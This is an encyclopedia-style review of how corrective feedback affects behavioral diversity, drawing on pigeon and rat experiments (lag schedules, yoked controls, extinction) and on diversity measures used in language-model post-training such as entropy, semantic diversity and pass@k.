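# Whether human corrective feedback suppresses or preserves behavioral diversity in learners

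## Corrective feedback, behavioral diversity and how each is measured

Corrective feedback is any signal meant to change what a learner does, such as a withheld reward, a penalty, a rating, a written comment, or a model answer. Behavioral diversity, or variability, is how widely the learner spreads its behavior across the options available to it. Psychologists have studied how feedback affects diversity since the early twentieth century, mostly in animals that press levers or peck keys. Machine-learning researchers have recently encountered the same problem, because the training that makes language models more useful also tends to make their answers more alike.

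A drop in behavioral diversity is a loss if correction removes good alternatives as well as errors. Suppose a child tries five methods on a type of puzzle, and two of them never work. If correction leaves the three good methods, it has done its job. If it leaves only one, the child has also dropped two good methods that nobody objected to, and may need them when the puzzle changes.

### Kinds of feedback

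Whether corrective feedback suppresses or preserves behavioral diversity may depend partly on how much a learner can infer from it. Suppose a student translates a French sentence that has a dozen acceptable English translations. If a teacher who normally praises good translations does not praise this one, the student knows only that it failed to earn praise, and cannot tell whether the problem was the verb, the word order or the teacher's inattention. A student who receives a penalty, such as a lost mark, learns that the attempt was wrong, but not what would be right or whether translations they have yet to try would be acceptable. How much a learner gains from a penalty also depends on the error. Hamdan and Yuret (2025), in *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?*, trained language models on multiple-choice questions and found that plausible near-misses had more influence than other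 wrong answers.

A comparative rating ranks one attempt above another, so the student doesn't learn whether both would pass or neither would. This matters for diversity because a good rendering that loses to a slightly better one gets the same rating as a bad one would. A critique ("the tense is wrong") identifies the fault, so the student can fix it and keep everything else. A reference answer, here the teacher's own translation, shows one way to succeed. It doesn't imply that the other eleven renderings are wrong, but a student who just copies it will stop using them.

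These categories are harder to separate in human learners. In experiments from 1986, the psychologist Allen Neuringer asked people to produce random sequences and showed them graphs of their performance after every 100 responses. Neuringer treated the graphs as rewards. In *A Critical Review of the Support for Variability as an Operant Dimension*, Nergaard and Holth (2020) point out that the graphs came with advice on how to adjust, so the feedback may have worked as instruction.

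### Terms from behavior analysis

Behavior analysis, the branch of psychology that explains behavior by its consequences, has stricter terms for some of these ideas. A consequence is reinforcement if it makes the behavior it follows more frequent, and punishment if it makes that behavior less frequent. Both terms are defined by effect, not intent, so praise that leaves a child's behavior unchanged is not reinforcement. Extinction is the end of reinforcement for a behavior that used to earn it, as when a lever stops delivering food. A contingency is the rule for what a learner must do to get a reward. An experimenter can give a rat food for any lever press, for presses on the left lever only, or only for a sequence of presses that differs from the last five (a lag schedule), and the rat will behave differently in each case.

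In behavior analysis, negative reinforcement strengthens a behavior by removing something unpleasant. For example, a car's warning chime stops when the driver fastens the seat belt, which makes the driver more likely to buckle up next time. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* (Zhu, Xia and colleagues, 2025) uses the phrase for nearly the opposite. It scores a model's answers +1 if correct and −1 if wrong, and calls training on the wrong ones "negative sample reinforcement". This training makes the wrong answers less probable, which a behavior analyst would call punishment. "Penalizing errors" is a safer name for it in either field.

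Withholding a reward and imposing a penalty are also more alike in machine learning than in animal experiments. For a rat, getting no food is quite different from getting an electric shock, but language model training can erase the difference. Zhu and colleagues note that common training algorithms shift the rewards in each batch so that they average zero. A wrong answer then ends up below average whether it originally scored 0 or −1, and the model becomes less likely to give it. This is not a close match for extinction. Simpler algorithms don't closely match it either, because they adjust the model in proportion to the raw reward, so an answer that scores 0 changes nothing.

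### How a language model learns

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one) and writes by drawing one token after another. Those probabilities are its policy. In the first stage of training, pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in a huge body of text. The main body of pretraining text for Olmo 3, an open family of models examined in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026), contained six trillion tokens. Next, in supervised fine-tuning, the model imitates example answers. One version of Olmo 3 imitated about 2.3 million worked solutions written by two other models. Developers then train the model using judgments of which answers are better. In preference training, they take pairs of answers and raise the probability of the better one relative to the other. In reinforcement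 learning from human feedback (RLHF), they build a predictor of human ratings and train the model to score well on it. Where a program can check the answer, as in much of mathematics and coding, the program can supply the reward instead of the predictor.

Hamdan and Yuret observe that only this last phase exposes the model to answers that someone has marked as wrong or inferior. Before that, the model only has text to imitate. The division has exceptions. *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) describes how developers can also place wrong answers in the prompt as warnings, or have a stronger model rewrite them into corrected examples for the student model to imitate.

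### Measures of diversity

Behavior analysts mostly rely on the U-value. Suppose a learner has n possible behaviors, and p₁, p₂ and so on are the shares of its responses that fall on each. Then

U = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + … + pₙ log pₙ) / log n

The numerator is Shannon's entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty. Dividing it by log n, its largest possible value, puts U on a scale from 0 (one behavior, always repeated) to 1 (an even spread). *The Predictably Unpredictable Operant* (Neuringer and Jensen, 2012) illustrates why the division helps. An animal that makes four responses on two levers has 16 possible sequences, and if it uses them all equally, its entropy is 4 bits. With a third lever, there are 81 sequences, and equal use gives 6.34 bits. U is 1 in both cases. Some researchers omit the division but still call the result U, so in *Renewal of spatial response distributions in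 rats* (Benavides, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026), U for five levers ranges from 0 to 2.3.

U does not reflect the order of responses. In *An analysis of U-Value as a measure of variability*, Kong, McEwan and colleagues (2017) simulated learners with four options and 100 responses. A learner that repeated the sequence 1-2-3-4 scored a perfect 1, even though every response was predictable, while learners that chose at random scored between 0.95 and 0.99. For this reason, Nergaard and Holth object to treating U as an index of unpredictability.

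The U scale is also uneven. A learner that uses only 8 of 16 options, but uses them equally, still gets a U of about 0.75, and Kong and colleagues show that uneven use of all 16 can produce the same figure. Small samples can lower U, which Benavides and colleagues flag as a particular problem in extinction, when animals respond less and less. *Behavioral variability, elimination of responses, and delay-of-reinforcement gradients*, a study of rats that poked their noses into holes, points out that entropy, on which U is based, ignores how far apart the holes are, so two neighboring holes count as just as different as two at opposite ends of the box.

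For language models, the closest measure to U is token entropy, which applies the same sum to the model's probabilities for the next token and is usually averaged over many positions. Zhu and colleagues track entropy through training as a gauge of diversity. It takes little extra computation because the model already produces those probabilities, but it measures variety in wording rather than in ideas. If "so" and "therefore" are equally likely at some point in a proof, entropy there is high, even though both may lead to the same proof. Average entropy can also be low when the model could produce two quite different proofs, if a single early token decides between them and every later token is nearly certain.

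Semantic diversity is meant to measure how much answers differ in meaning. Karouzos and colleagues draw 16 answers to each prompt and use a separate model to turn each answer into a vector, so that texts with similar meanings lie close together. They then average the distance between vectors over all pairs. An average of 0 means that the 16 answers are interchangeable. They also report the Vendi score, which converts the same similarities into an effective number of different answers, from 1 to 16.

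These measures are only as reliable as the vectors they use. Two essays that argue opposite sides in the same vocabulary can have similar vectors, so the study separately measures logical contradiction and, in code, program structure. A measure of spread also cannot show which viewpoints a model has lost, as the study acknowledges.

Pass@k comes at diversity indirectly. It is the share of problems that a model solves in at least one of k attempts. To estimate it, Zhu and colleagues draw n answers to a problem, count the c correct ones, and compute the chance that a random k of the n would include a correct answer:

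pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a, and the final figure is the average over all problems. With 4 correct answers out of 16, pass@1 is 0.25, pass@2 is 0.45 and pass@8 is 0.96. A high pass@1 means that the model is reliable, while a high pass@k at large k means that at least one of the approaches it can produce works. Researchers therefore read a fall at large k as a sign of narrowing. But pass@k doesn't measure whether correct answers differ, so a model that gives the same correct solution 16 times scores 1. It also needs answers that someone can check, so it is of little use for poems.

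### Total and acceptable diversity

The larger problem is that U, token entropy and semantic diversity count errors as diversity when researchers apply them to everything a learner does, so the results can mislead. Suppose a learner spreads its behavior evenly over ten options, four of which are acceptable. Training then changes the mix in one of three ways.

| What the learner does | U over all ten | U over the four acceptable | pass@1 |
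|---|---|---|---|
| Before training: all ten equally | 1 | 1 | 0.40 |
| After: the four acceptable, equally | 0.60 | 1 | 1 |
| After: one acceptable behavior only | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| After: one acceptable behavior and all six errors, equally | 0.85 | 0 | 0.14 |

In the second row, U drops from 1 to 0.60 (log 4 divided by log 10), although the learner keeps every good behavior. The last row is the worst outcome by any sensible standard, yet its overall U is well above that of the second. Pass@k doesn't distinguish the second row, where four good behaviors survive, from the third, where only one does. Every attempt succeeds in both rows, so pass@k equals 1 for any k.

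Acceptable diversity is diversity counted only among behaviors that meet the task's standard. On six sets of problems with checkable answers, Karouzos and colleagues compute semantic diversity once over all 16 answers to a problem and once over only the correct ones. If training lowers the first figure but not the second, the model has shed errors. It has lost good alternatives if the second figure falls. The second figure can be computed only for problems the model answered correctly at least twice. A weak model is therefore measured mainly on problems that are easy for it, and a comparison with a stronger model can end up comparing easy problems with hard ones.

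Someone also has to decide which responses count as acceptable. In many animal experiments this is simple because every recorded response could have earned food, so any narrowing is a loss of acceptable behavior. Short stories and contested moral questions have no such rule, so a drop in total diversity is hard to interpret.

### Two predictions

Behavior analysis predicts that reward narrows behavior unless earning it requires variety. Edward Thorndike reported the classic observation in 1911. A cat shut in a cage scrambled about and clawed at the walls until something it did happened to open the door, and over repeated trials its escapes became quicker and more uniform. According to Neuringer and Jensen, some psychologists went on to conclude that reinforcement necessarily constrains behavior. Neuringer (2004) disagreed, arguing that reward often produces repetition but produces diverse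 behavior when it depends on variation.

The other prediction is that withholding reward makes behavior more varied, because animals begin to try less usual responses when their usual one is no longer rewarded. Nergaard and Holth think this also explains lag schedules, which withhold reward for repeated responses. On their account, the animal keeps varying because of this local extinction, together with ordinary reward for whatever it tries next, so the reward need not strengthen variety itself.

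For language models, the predictions are that rewarding correct answers will concentrate output on a few of them, and that penalizing errors will maintain or increase variety. The second prediction rests on a weaker analogy, because a rat can press a lever less often, or stop, when it no longer delivers a reward, whereas a model must still respond to its prompt. Any probability that a penalty removes from one answer therefore goes to others, which may be good alternatives or different mistakes.

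## Pigeons rewarded for pecking sequences

In the 1980s, the psychologist Barry Schwartz disagreed with Suzanne Page and Allen Neuringer about whether reward can make behavior more varied. Both sides tested pigeons on nearly the same task, and much of the disagreement stemmed from one of its rules.

In *Development Of Complex, Stereotyped Behavior In Pigeons*, Schwartz (1980) gave the birds two keys to peck and a five-by-five grid of lights. Each trial began with the top left light on. A peck on the left key moved the light one column to the right, and a peck on the right key moved it one row down. The bird got food when the light reached the bottom right corner, which took exactly four pecks on each key, in any order. A fifth peck on either key ended the trial without food.

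*Reinforcement Creates Behavioral Units* (Schwartz, 1981) describes 12 pigeons that earned food by pecking each of two keys four times, in any of the 70 possible orders. Each pigeon developed one dominant sequence, which for most birds was LLLLRRRR (four pecks on the left key, then four on the right) or the reverse. These dominant sequences made up about 90% of all trials. This is a loss of acceptable diversity, because the birds stopped using dozens of sequences that would also have earned food.

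The task probably encouraged simple sequences. LLLLRRRR needs only one switch between keys, while a bird that switches often has to keep two running counts and loses the trial if it gets either wrong. After 40 training sessions, birds still lost 34% of trials by pecking one key a fifth time.

Schwartz then tried to reward variety directly. To earn food, pigeons now had to peck each key four times, in a sequence different from the one on the previous trial. This is a lag 1 schedule with an extra constraint. Birds that had already settled on a favorite sequence earned food on only 36% of trials. Long practice at repeating might have made them inflexible, so Schwartz (1982), in *Failure To Produce Response Variability With Reinforcement*, started again with untrained pigeons. He then taught the birds to alternate between two sequences before bringing back the requirement to vary. With both approaches,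 no bird produced more than a few different sequences or collected more than half of the available rewards.

The birds could learn other rules about sequences. In the 1980 experiments, they learned to start with two left pecks, or with a left peck and then a right, when food depended on it. Schwartz concluded that the birds' difficulty was specifically with varying their sequences. He suggested that a reward provides information about which actions produce food, but is also pleasant, and that the pleasure makes an animal repeat what it has just done even when this means getting less food.

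### The four-per-key rule

To find out how much food a bird would earn on Schwartz's task if it varied its pecks, Page and Neuringer (1985) had a computer choose left or right at random for each peck. It earned food on only 29% of simulated trials, less than the pigeons had. That is close to the share of possible sequences that meet the four-per-key rule. Of the 256 ways to make eight pecks on two keys, only 70, or 27%, have four on each. The task also required each sequence to differ from the one on the previous trial, but a random responder would repeat a sequence only about once in 256 trials, so nearly all its failures come from the four-per-key rule.

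The same arithmetic gives the share of trials on which other ways of pecking would earn food, if food also requires a change from the previous trial.

| What the bird does | With the four-per-key rule | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats LLLLRRRR on every trial | 0% | 0% |
| Pecks at random | 27% | over 99% |
| Alternates LLLLRRRR with sequences that have too many pecks on one key | 50% | 100% |
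| Alternates LLLLRRRR with RRRRLLLL | 100% | 100% |

With the rule in force, a bird that repeated one favorite sequence and failed on alternate trials would earn rewards on 50% of trials, nearly twice the rate of a bird that varied at random. The failures would help, because a failed trial between two uses of the favorite makes the second use count as a change. None of Schwartz's birds exceeded 50% in 1982.

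When Page and Neuringer dropped the four-per-key rule and required only a change in the sequence, pigeons earned food on more than 90% of trials. The birds failed again, as Schwartz's had, once the researchers restored the rule. Schwartz reviewed the new evidence in 1988 and accepted that reward could produce random-like pecking in pigeons.

The rule doesn't fully explain the earlier failure. Some of Schwartz's birds had just learned to alternate between LLLLRRRR and RRRRLLLL, and if they had continued, they would have earned food on every trial that they pecked accurately. The rule made random pecking a poor way to earn food, but that doesn't explain why these birds gave up a pattern that worked.

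The rule against pecking one key a fifth time also seems to have reduced the birds' success more than their variety. Nergaard and Holth point out that in one of Page and Neuringer's comparisons, birds earned much less food with the rule than without it, but the percentage of different sequences per session was almost the same. In another comparison, a direct replication of Schwartz's procedure, variety was higher with the rule. Page and Neuringer's explanation was that a lag 1 schedule demands very little variety, and that birds could detect how little more easily when there was no other way to fail. Under the rule, a bird could lose food only by repeating a sequence or by pecking one key a fifth time. If birds repeated sequences no more often than they did without the rule, the extra losses came mainly from fifth pecks, and some of the variety Page and Neuringer counted came from errors.

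A side constraint can undermine a trainer's request for variety. A teacher might want pupils to try a new essay structure every week but fail any essay over 500 words. Unfamiliar structures are more likely to run long, so a pupil who returns to a safe structure every other week may pass more often than one who keeps experimenting. The teacher may then conclude that the pupils can't or won't vary, when the word limit makes varying riskier. A simulation like Page and Neuringer's is an easy way to check for this problem in advance. If a learner that varies at random would rarely succeed under the rules, the rules don't reward variety much.

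### The same rewards without the requirement

Page and Neuringer's birds might have varied their pecking because they sometimes missed rewards, rather than because variety was rewarded. A pigeon on a lag schedule sometimes gets no food, and animals often become more variable when food stops coming. Schwartz had already suggested this explanation for earlier experiments in which animals had seemed to learn to vary.

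To test this, Page and Neuringer used what psychologists call a yoked control. It had two phases.

1. In the first, a bird earned food only for sequences that differed from recent ones, and the computer recorded which trials ended in food and which in a timeout (a short period without any chance of food).
2. In the second, the computer replayed that record to the same bird regardless of what it pecked. If the bird had earned food on trials 1 and 2 and then lost trial 3 by repeating itself, trials 1 and 2 now ended in food and trial 3 in a timeout, even if the bird did something new on trial 3.

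The two phases therefore had the same numbers of rewards and misses, at the same points. The bird was still significantly more varied when food depended on variety, which suggests that misses alone did not cause the variety. Several other laboratories have since found the same difference.

In *Persistence and Relapse of Reinforced Behavioral Variability* (Galizio, Frye and colleagues, 2018), ten pigeons made sequences of four pecks, of which 16 are possible. When the keys were one color, the birds were on a lag 10 schedule. When the keys were another color, they were on a yoked schedule, which gave food at the same overall rate regardless of the sequence but did not replay the rewards trial by trial. On the lag schedule, birds used 14 of the 16 sequences on average, and no bird used any one sequence in more than 22% of its trials. On the yoked schedule, they used about 6 sequences on average,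 and every bird's most common sequence was four pecks on a single key, which made up between 48% and 100% of its trials.

The yoked birds' results also settle a doubt about Schwartz's first finding. These birds narrowed to one or a few sequences even though a fifth peck carried no penalty and any of the 16 sequences could have earned food. Reward without a requirement to vary was enough to suppress acceptable behavior, although the birds may also have been saving effort, since pecking one key four times avoids a walk across the box.

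Hopson, Burt and Neuringer (2002) separated the effect of rewarding variety from the effect of missed rewards in another way. They alternated, without any signal, between rewarding rats for varied sequences of lever presses and rewarding them only for LLLL. Variety rose after the switch to rewarded variety and fell after the switch to rewarded repetition. Rats missed more rewards right after either switch, so if missed rewards alone made them more variable, variety should have risen both times.

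Animals can also learn when to vary. Page and Neuringer rewarded pigeons for varying their pecking sequences when the keys were red and for repeating the sequence LRRLL when the keys were blue, and the birds learned to do both. When the experimenters swapped the colors, the birds changed their behavior to match. A learner can therefore be repetitive in one setting and varied in another, so measuring its behavior in only one setting could give the wrong impression of how much diversity it has lost.

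### How much variety, and how often the reward comes

A lag schedule requires more variety as the lag increases. Page and Neuringer raised the lag from 5 to 50 for sequences of eight pecks, and the percentage of different sequences rose until lag 25, then dropped slightly. Weak requirements often produce a predictable routine. Machado (1992) made a peck on the left or right key more likely to produce food the less often the pigeon had recently used that key, and the pigeons came to alternate strictly between the two. With sequences of four pecks, Abreu-Rodrigues and colleagues (2005) found that pigeons developed efficient fixed cycles at lag 1 and lag 5, but not at lag 10. A trainer who requires only that each attempt differ from the last may therefore get a learner who alternates between two responses.

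More demanding reward schedules can bring animals' behavior close to random. Blough (1966) rewarded pigeons for varying the time between pecks on a single key. He divided the possible gaps into 16 ranges, sized so that a random responder would use them equally often, and gave food only when the latest gap fell in the range that the bird had used least over its last 150 pecks. The distribution of gaps came close to that of a random process, but their order was less random because gaps tended to follow others of similar length.

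In such comparisons, a harder requirement usually means less food, so the extra variety might come from hunger or frustration. Blough's experiment and Machado's experiments with key sequences (1989, 1992) controlled for this by holding the frequency of reward constant while changing the requirement. Variety still increased with the requirement, from low to intermediate to high.

Grunow and Neuringer (2002) then varied the requirement for reward and the frequency of reward independently. They trained four groups of rats on sequences of responses and rewarded a sequence only if it had been rare enough in the rat's recent behavior. Each group had a different threshold for rarity. At first, every sequence that met the threshold earned food. Later, food came no more than about once a minute, and finally no more than about once every five minutes.

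The effect of scarcer food depended on how much variety the rats needed to earn it. As food became rarer, variety rose slightly in the group with the most lenient standard, fell in the group with the strictest, and did not change in the two groups between them. These effects were statistically significant but small. At every frequency of food, the strictest group remained far more varied than the most lenient one, so the requirement mattered more than the frequency in this experiment. Withholding rewards to make a learner's behavior more varied may therefore work if the learner has a repetitive habit, but may backfire if it is already varying because variety is rewarded.

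### Whether reward strengthens variety itself

Neuringer concluded that variability is an operant dimension of behavior, meaning that consequences can raise or lower it, just as they can change the force or speed of a lever press. Neuringer also proposed that animals have some internal source of randomness, which they use more when random behavior is rewarded.

Nergaard and Holth accept the results but attribute them to local extinction, which would make variety a by-product. Suppose a pigeon on a lag 5 schedule gets food for LLRR. The food makes LLRR more likely, so the bird soon repeats it and gets nothing. LLRR then weakens, and the bird tries another sequence, perhaps LRRR, which earns food because it hasn't occurred recently. The bird then repeats LRRR until it stops earning food, and moves on to another sequence. Over a session the bird uses many sequences about equally, although it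 has only learned to repeat whatever was just rewarded and to drop it when the food stops. Machado and others had earlier proposed similar accounts.

If this is right, the yoked control does not rule out extinction as the cause, because it matches how often trials go unrewarded but not which sequences go unrewarded. A yoked bird that pecks LLLL on every trial gets as much food as it would for any other sequence, so it has no reason to stop, even though some trials end without food. On a lag schedule, the unrewarded trials are specifically those in which the bird repeats itself. The experiment by Hopson and colleagues has the same limitation. During the periods that rewarded only LLLL, varied sequences went unrewarded, so the by-product account also predicts that variety would fall.

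Animals' behavior from one trial to the next gives the by-product account some support. In Neuringer's own experiments, an animal was more likely to repeat a sequence that had just earned food and less likely to repeat one that had just led to a timeout. When Cherot, Jones and Neuringer (1996) gave food only after four sequences had met the requirement to vary, animals varied most in the first two and became more repetitive as the food approached. Most learned behavior becomes more accurate as a reward approaches, so this drop in variety is unexpected if reward had strengthened variety itself.

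Nergaard and Holth find several other oddities. Animals ordinarily learn a response more slowly when more time or more actions separate it from the reward, but pigeons and rats do better on variability schedules when the experimenter spaces out their responses. When Morris required pigeons to make four-peck sequences that differed from their last two, they succeeded on under 32% of trials if they could peck freely and on about 75% if the lights went out for two seconds after each peck. Page and Neuringer also found that pigeons met the requirement more often with eight pecks per sequence than with four, even though the pecks within a sequence were no more varied.

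Both sides can explain these results. In Nergaard and Holth's view, pauses and extra pecks make a pattern harder to repeat, so it breaks down sooner. In Neuringer's view, they make it harder for the animal to remember its earlier pecks, and remembering them interferes with behaving randomly. The benefit of longer sequences may also not be psychological, because an animal that pecks just as haphazardly is much less likely to repeat a recent sequence by chance when there are 256 possible sequences instead of 16.

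Most experiments on rewarded variety since 1985 have included a forced pause, so some of the variety that researchers credit to the schedule may depend on the pause. The pause can't explain the difference between lag and yoked conditions when both include it, but a lag schedule alone may produce much less variety than the published figures suggest.

Page and Neuringer had anticipated and rejected something like the by-product account. They had tried and failed to teach pigeons to repeat one specific eight-peck sequence, so they doubted that their birds could be repeating eight-peck sequences and then dropping them. Nergaard and Holth reply that the bird may be repeating something smaller, such as a single peck or a pair of pecks. Another possible reply is that pigeons can repeat eight-peck sequences when they can choose a simple one for themselves, as Schwartz's birds did on about 90% of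 trials.

Page and Neuringer's best evidence against the by-product account may be a lag 5 session in which a pigeon earned food on every trial, so extinction during that session cannot have caused the variety. Nergaard and Holth answer that the bird could have been repeating a fixed cycle, as other pigeons did at lag 5, and that extinction could have taught it the cycle earlier. This explanation is plausible for easy schedules but less convincing for demanding ones, where such cycles become too long to remember. However, birds on demanding schedules also earn food much less reliably.

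Machado (1997) proposed a simpler explanation, that lag schedules may produce variety as a by-product of rewarding switches between keys, because pigeons that switch often have trouble repeating a sequence exactly. He rewarded pigeons for any sequence with enough switches, so a bird could have earned all its food by repeating LRLL. The birds still varied about as much as they did on a lag schedule. Doughty and Galizio (2015) rewarded switches in shorter sequences, which are easier to repeat, and found that this was no longer enough to produce variety.

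### Persistence and relapse

If reward maintains variety, ending the reward should eventually reduce it, and bringing the reward back should restore it. Galizio and colleagues tested this with a lag 8 schedule under two key colors. They stopped all food under one color for ten sessions and kept the schedule going under the other. Variety stayed high under the color that still earned food. Under the other color, it held up for the first five sessions, then declined slightly, and it recovered when food returned. In the last five sessions without food, birds still used about 14 of the 16 sequences, but some had developed strong favorites, including one bird that pecked RRRR in 65% of its sequences.

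The drop was larger in the experiment that compared a lag 10 schedule with a yoked condition, when the researchers stopped food under both colors. After ten sessions without food, the birds used about 9 sequences under the lag color, down from 14. The researchers then gave two free portions of food near the start of each period, and the birds went back to using 14. Their U-value also rose again under the lag color, but it did not change significantly under the yoked color. The food seems to have revived the varied behavior it had been used to reward.

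Part of the apparent loss may come from the small samples left by extinction, although the researchers pooled five sessions for each estimate of U and excluded estimates based on 25 or fewer trials. The free food might also have arrived by chance just after a peck and so rewarded it.

The results count against the simplest version of the extinction account, in which missed rewards alone keep an animal varying. Variety fell over ten or fifteen sessions without food, even though the pigeons missed every reward. The results don't count against Nergaard and Holth's account, because the cycle they propose stops if food no longer strengthens each new sequence. Galizio and colleagues conclude that their results support the operant view but don't rule out the by-product accounts.

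Rewarded variety is also more persistent than rewarded repetition in some respects. Alcohol, amphetamine and delays before food disrupt animals that must repeat a sequence, but have little effect on how much animals vary when they must vary to earn food. Nergaard and Holth take this as a sign that variety differs from ordinary learned behavior. The difference may have more to do with the two tasks, because anything that makes pecking noisier will spoil an exact repetition but leave an already random pattern random.

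The last experiment by Galizio and colleagues tested for resurgence, the return of an old behavior when a newer one is no longer rewarded. They rewarded five pigeons for varying their sequences and another five for repeating recent ones. Both groups then spent 25 sessions earning food only for repetition, after which food stopped altogether. Both became more varied when the food stopped. The birds previously rewarded for variety went from about 9 sequences back up to 15, while the comparison birds, rewarded for repetition throughout the experiment, went from about 8 to 13. U-values rose by a similar amount in both groups. The first group's increase is consistent with resurgence, but the sudden loss of food could account for both increases. Several comparison birds had also been rewarded for variety before, in the lag 10 experiment.

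Nergaard and Holth think that peck sequences on two identical keys will never settle the dispute, because nobody can tell whether a pigeon that pecks LLRR is performing one action, two or four. They recommend experiments with several clearly different actions and no forced pauses. An observer could then check whether an animal repeats actions that earn food and drops those that don't, or whether it switches to a new action even when the last one hasn't failed.

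## Rats and pigeons when rewards stop or become rare

Animals' behavior can become more varied when rewards stop, even if variety was never rewarded. In 1951, Antonitis gave rats food for poking their noses anywhere along a horizontal slot 50 cm long. With practice, the rats came to use only one or a few places, although pokes anywhere along the slot were rewarded equally. When Antonitis stopped the food, their pokes spread out again. Other researchers have found that stopping rewards, known as extinction, also makes animals vary the force, number and form of their responses.

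Some learned patterns, however, survive extinction almost intact. When Schwartz (1981) stopped rewarding pigeons with food after each had settled on a favorite sequence of eight pecks, the birds pecked less and less but kept to their favorite sequences. Researchers have seen similar stability in animals trained to match one stimulus to another. Yet Stahlman, Roberts and Blaisdell (2010), in *Effect of Reward Probability on Spatial and Temporal Variation*, cite Schwartz's 1980 experiments on the same pecking task as a case in which extinction made pigeons' behavior more varied.

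### Favorites that stay favorites

Neuringer, Kornell and Olufs (2001) tried to reconcile these findings. They put rats in a box with a lever on each side of the food dispenser and a key on the far side of the box. The rats made sequences of three responses, with 27 sequences possible. One group earned food only for pressing the left lever, then the key, then the right lever. A second group earned food for sequences it had rarely used recently. A third, yoked group got food as often as the second, whatever sequence it made.

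The distant key made some sequences take more effort than others. The researchers wanted this difference because a rat that already used all 27 sequences equally could not become more varied. By the end of training, the first group mostly made the one sequence that was rewarded. The yoked rats favored easy sequences, such as three presses of the same lever. The rats that had to vary spread their responses most widely, but even they tended to avoid sequences that ended at the key, far from the food.

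Extinction then affected all three groups in much the same way. Over four sessions without food, the rats responded less and less. The most common sequences stayed the most common, while the rarest became slightly more frequent.

Suppose a rat divides its responses among four sequences in shares of 70%, 15%, 10% and 5%, and extinction changes these to 60%, 18%, 13% and 9%. The order of preference stays the same, but U, which measures overall spread, rises from 0.66 to 0.79. A researcher who looks at the favorite sequence will report that the habit persisted, while one who looks at U will report more variety. This difference in what researchers measured may explain much of the conflict between the two sets of findings.

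During extinction, the same flattening led the yoked rats to use good alternatives more often, since any sequence could have earned them food before. The rats that had to repeat one sequence made more errors, because every other sequence was wrong under the old rule.

The rats that had to vary became slightly more varied without food, which seems to conflict with Galizio and colleagues' finding that pigeons trained on lag schedules became less varied. Timing may explain part of the difference, because the rats had only four sessions without food, and in one of the pigeon experiments variety persisted for the first five. Small samples are unlikely to have caused the rats' increase, because they make U too low.

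### Rarer, smaller and later rewards

It is hard to tell why extinction makes animals' behavior more varied, because the animal also gets less food overall, responds more slowly and may be frustrated. Stahlman and colleagues add that reward may have been keeping the behavior consistent. Devenport (1984) trained rats to enter the odd-numbered arms of an eight-arm maze. In extinction they entered even-numbered arms more often, perhaps only because nothing drew them to the odd ones anymore.

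Researchers can avoid both problems by continuing to give some food, signaling how likely it is on each trial, and measuring a feature of the response that doesn't affect whether food comes. Gharib, Gade and Roberts (2004) did this with rats that pressed a bar. After one signal, a completed trial always ended in food, and after another it did so 25% of the time. The length of a press did not affect whether the rats got food, but it varied more when food was less likely. This fitted Gharib, Derby and Roberts's (2001) rule that animals vary the form of their responses more when they expect less reward.

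Stahlman and colleagues tested the rule on six pigeons that pecked a colored circle on a touchscreen. Each peck inside the circle had a 20% chance of ending the trial. The circle's color signaled the probability of getting three seconds of food at the end, which was 100%, 35.3%, 12.5%, 4.4%, 1.5% or 0.6%. Each bird made about 80,000 pecks over 66 daily sessions.

Reducing the chance of food from 100% to 12.5% did not change how widely the pecks spread from side to side. The spread increased clearly between 12.5% and 4.4%, and a little more below that. A second experiment with the same birds showed the same clear increase but no further change. Carelessness about the target doesn't explain the wider spread, because in the second experiment 61% of pecks landed inside the circle when the probability of food was 0.6%, compared with 49% when food was certain. Pecks outside the circle, which never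 produced food, also spread more widely when food was unlikely.

Other features of pecking did not follow the rule. The duration of pecks did not change, and their vertical spread was greatest when food was certain. The researchers think the food hopper below the screen drew the birds' pecks downward in that condition. When food was unlikely, the delay before the first peck of a trial was longer on average but no more variable. The researchers think these exceptions make sense for a foraging animal, because a pigeon gains nothing by varying how it approaches a food patch or how it eats, but may gain by varying where it searches.

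When rewards were less likely, the gaps between pecks became more variable, but most still lasted about one second. Roughly 2% of the gaps formed a separate group of long pauses, typically around ten seconds. The birds seem to have pecked normally most of the time and occasionally stopped paying attention to the task. The pauses made the timing more varied but didn't give the birds a new way of pecking.

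Stahlman and Blaisdell (2011), in *The modulation of operant variation by the probability, magnitude, and delay*, asked whether the size and delay of a reward also affect how much behavior varies. In their first experiment, six pigeons had either a 12.5% or a 4.4% chance of food, which lasted either 25.2 or 2.8 seconds. The horizontal spread of pecks (standard deviation) was 57 pixels when food was both unlikely and brief. It averaged 41 pixels in the other three conditions, which did not differ reliably from one another, so the lower chance of food increased the spread only when the food was also brief.

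A bird's expected reward per trial is the chance of food multiplied by its duration. This was 3.15, 1.11, 0.35 and 0.12 seconds in the four conditions, and only the last produced more spread. In the earlier experiment, spread jumped at a similar level, between 0.38 and 0.13 seconds. For these pigeons, expected reward may have affected spread only once it became very small.

The second experiment always gave brief access to food, either immediately or after four seconds of blank screen. The spread of pecks was 46 pixels when food was immediate and more likely, and averaged 80 in the other three conditions, so a delay increased variety as much as a drop in probability did. The delay did not change how often a completed trial ended in food, so its effect is hard to explain by hunger. Adding a delay to the less likely reward made no further difference, perhaps because the birds were already about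 as variable as they would get.

Distance can have a similar effect. In *Modulation of Variation by Response-Reward Spatial Proximity* (Leising, Ruprecht and Stahlman, 2014), rats pressed a lever either beside the food or on the opposite wall. In the second of two experiments, the time rats took to make their first press varied more when the lever was far from the food, but distance did not affect how long they held the lever down.

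### Expectation or weaker habits

One explanation for these results is that the animals had come to expect less reward. Stahlman and colleagues describe the possible benefit of trying a new action as a trade-off, in which the animal risks missing the reward for the old action but may discover something better. When the old action brings little reward, the animal has less to lose and more to gain by trying something new.

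The best support may be an experiment by Pecoraro, Timberlake and Tinsley (1999), which Leising and colleagues describe. After rats learned to find a 32% sugar solution in one arm of a maze, the experimenters replaced it with a 4% solution. These rats then visited more places and sampled more alternatives than rats that had only found the 4% solution. Both groups now had the same reward, so the difference must come from their earlier rewards.

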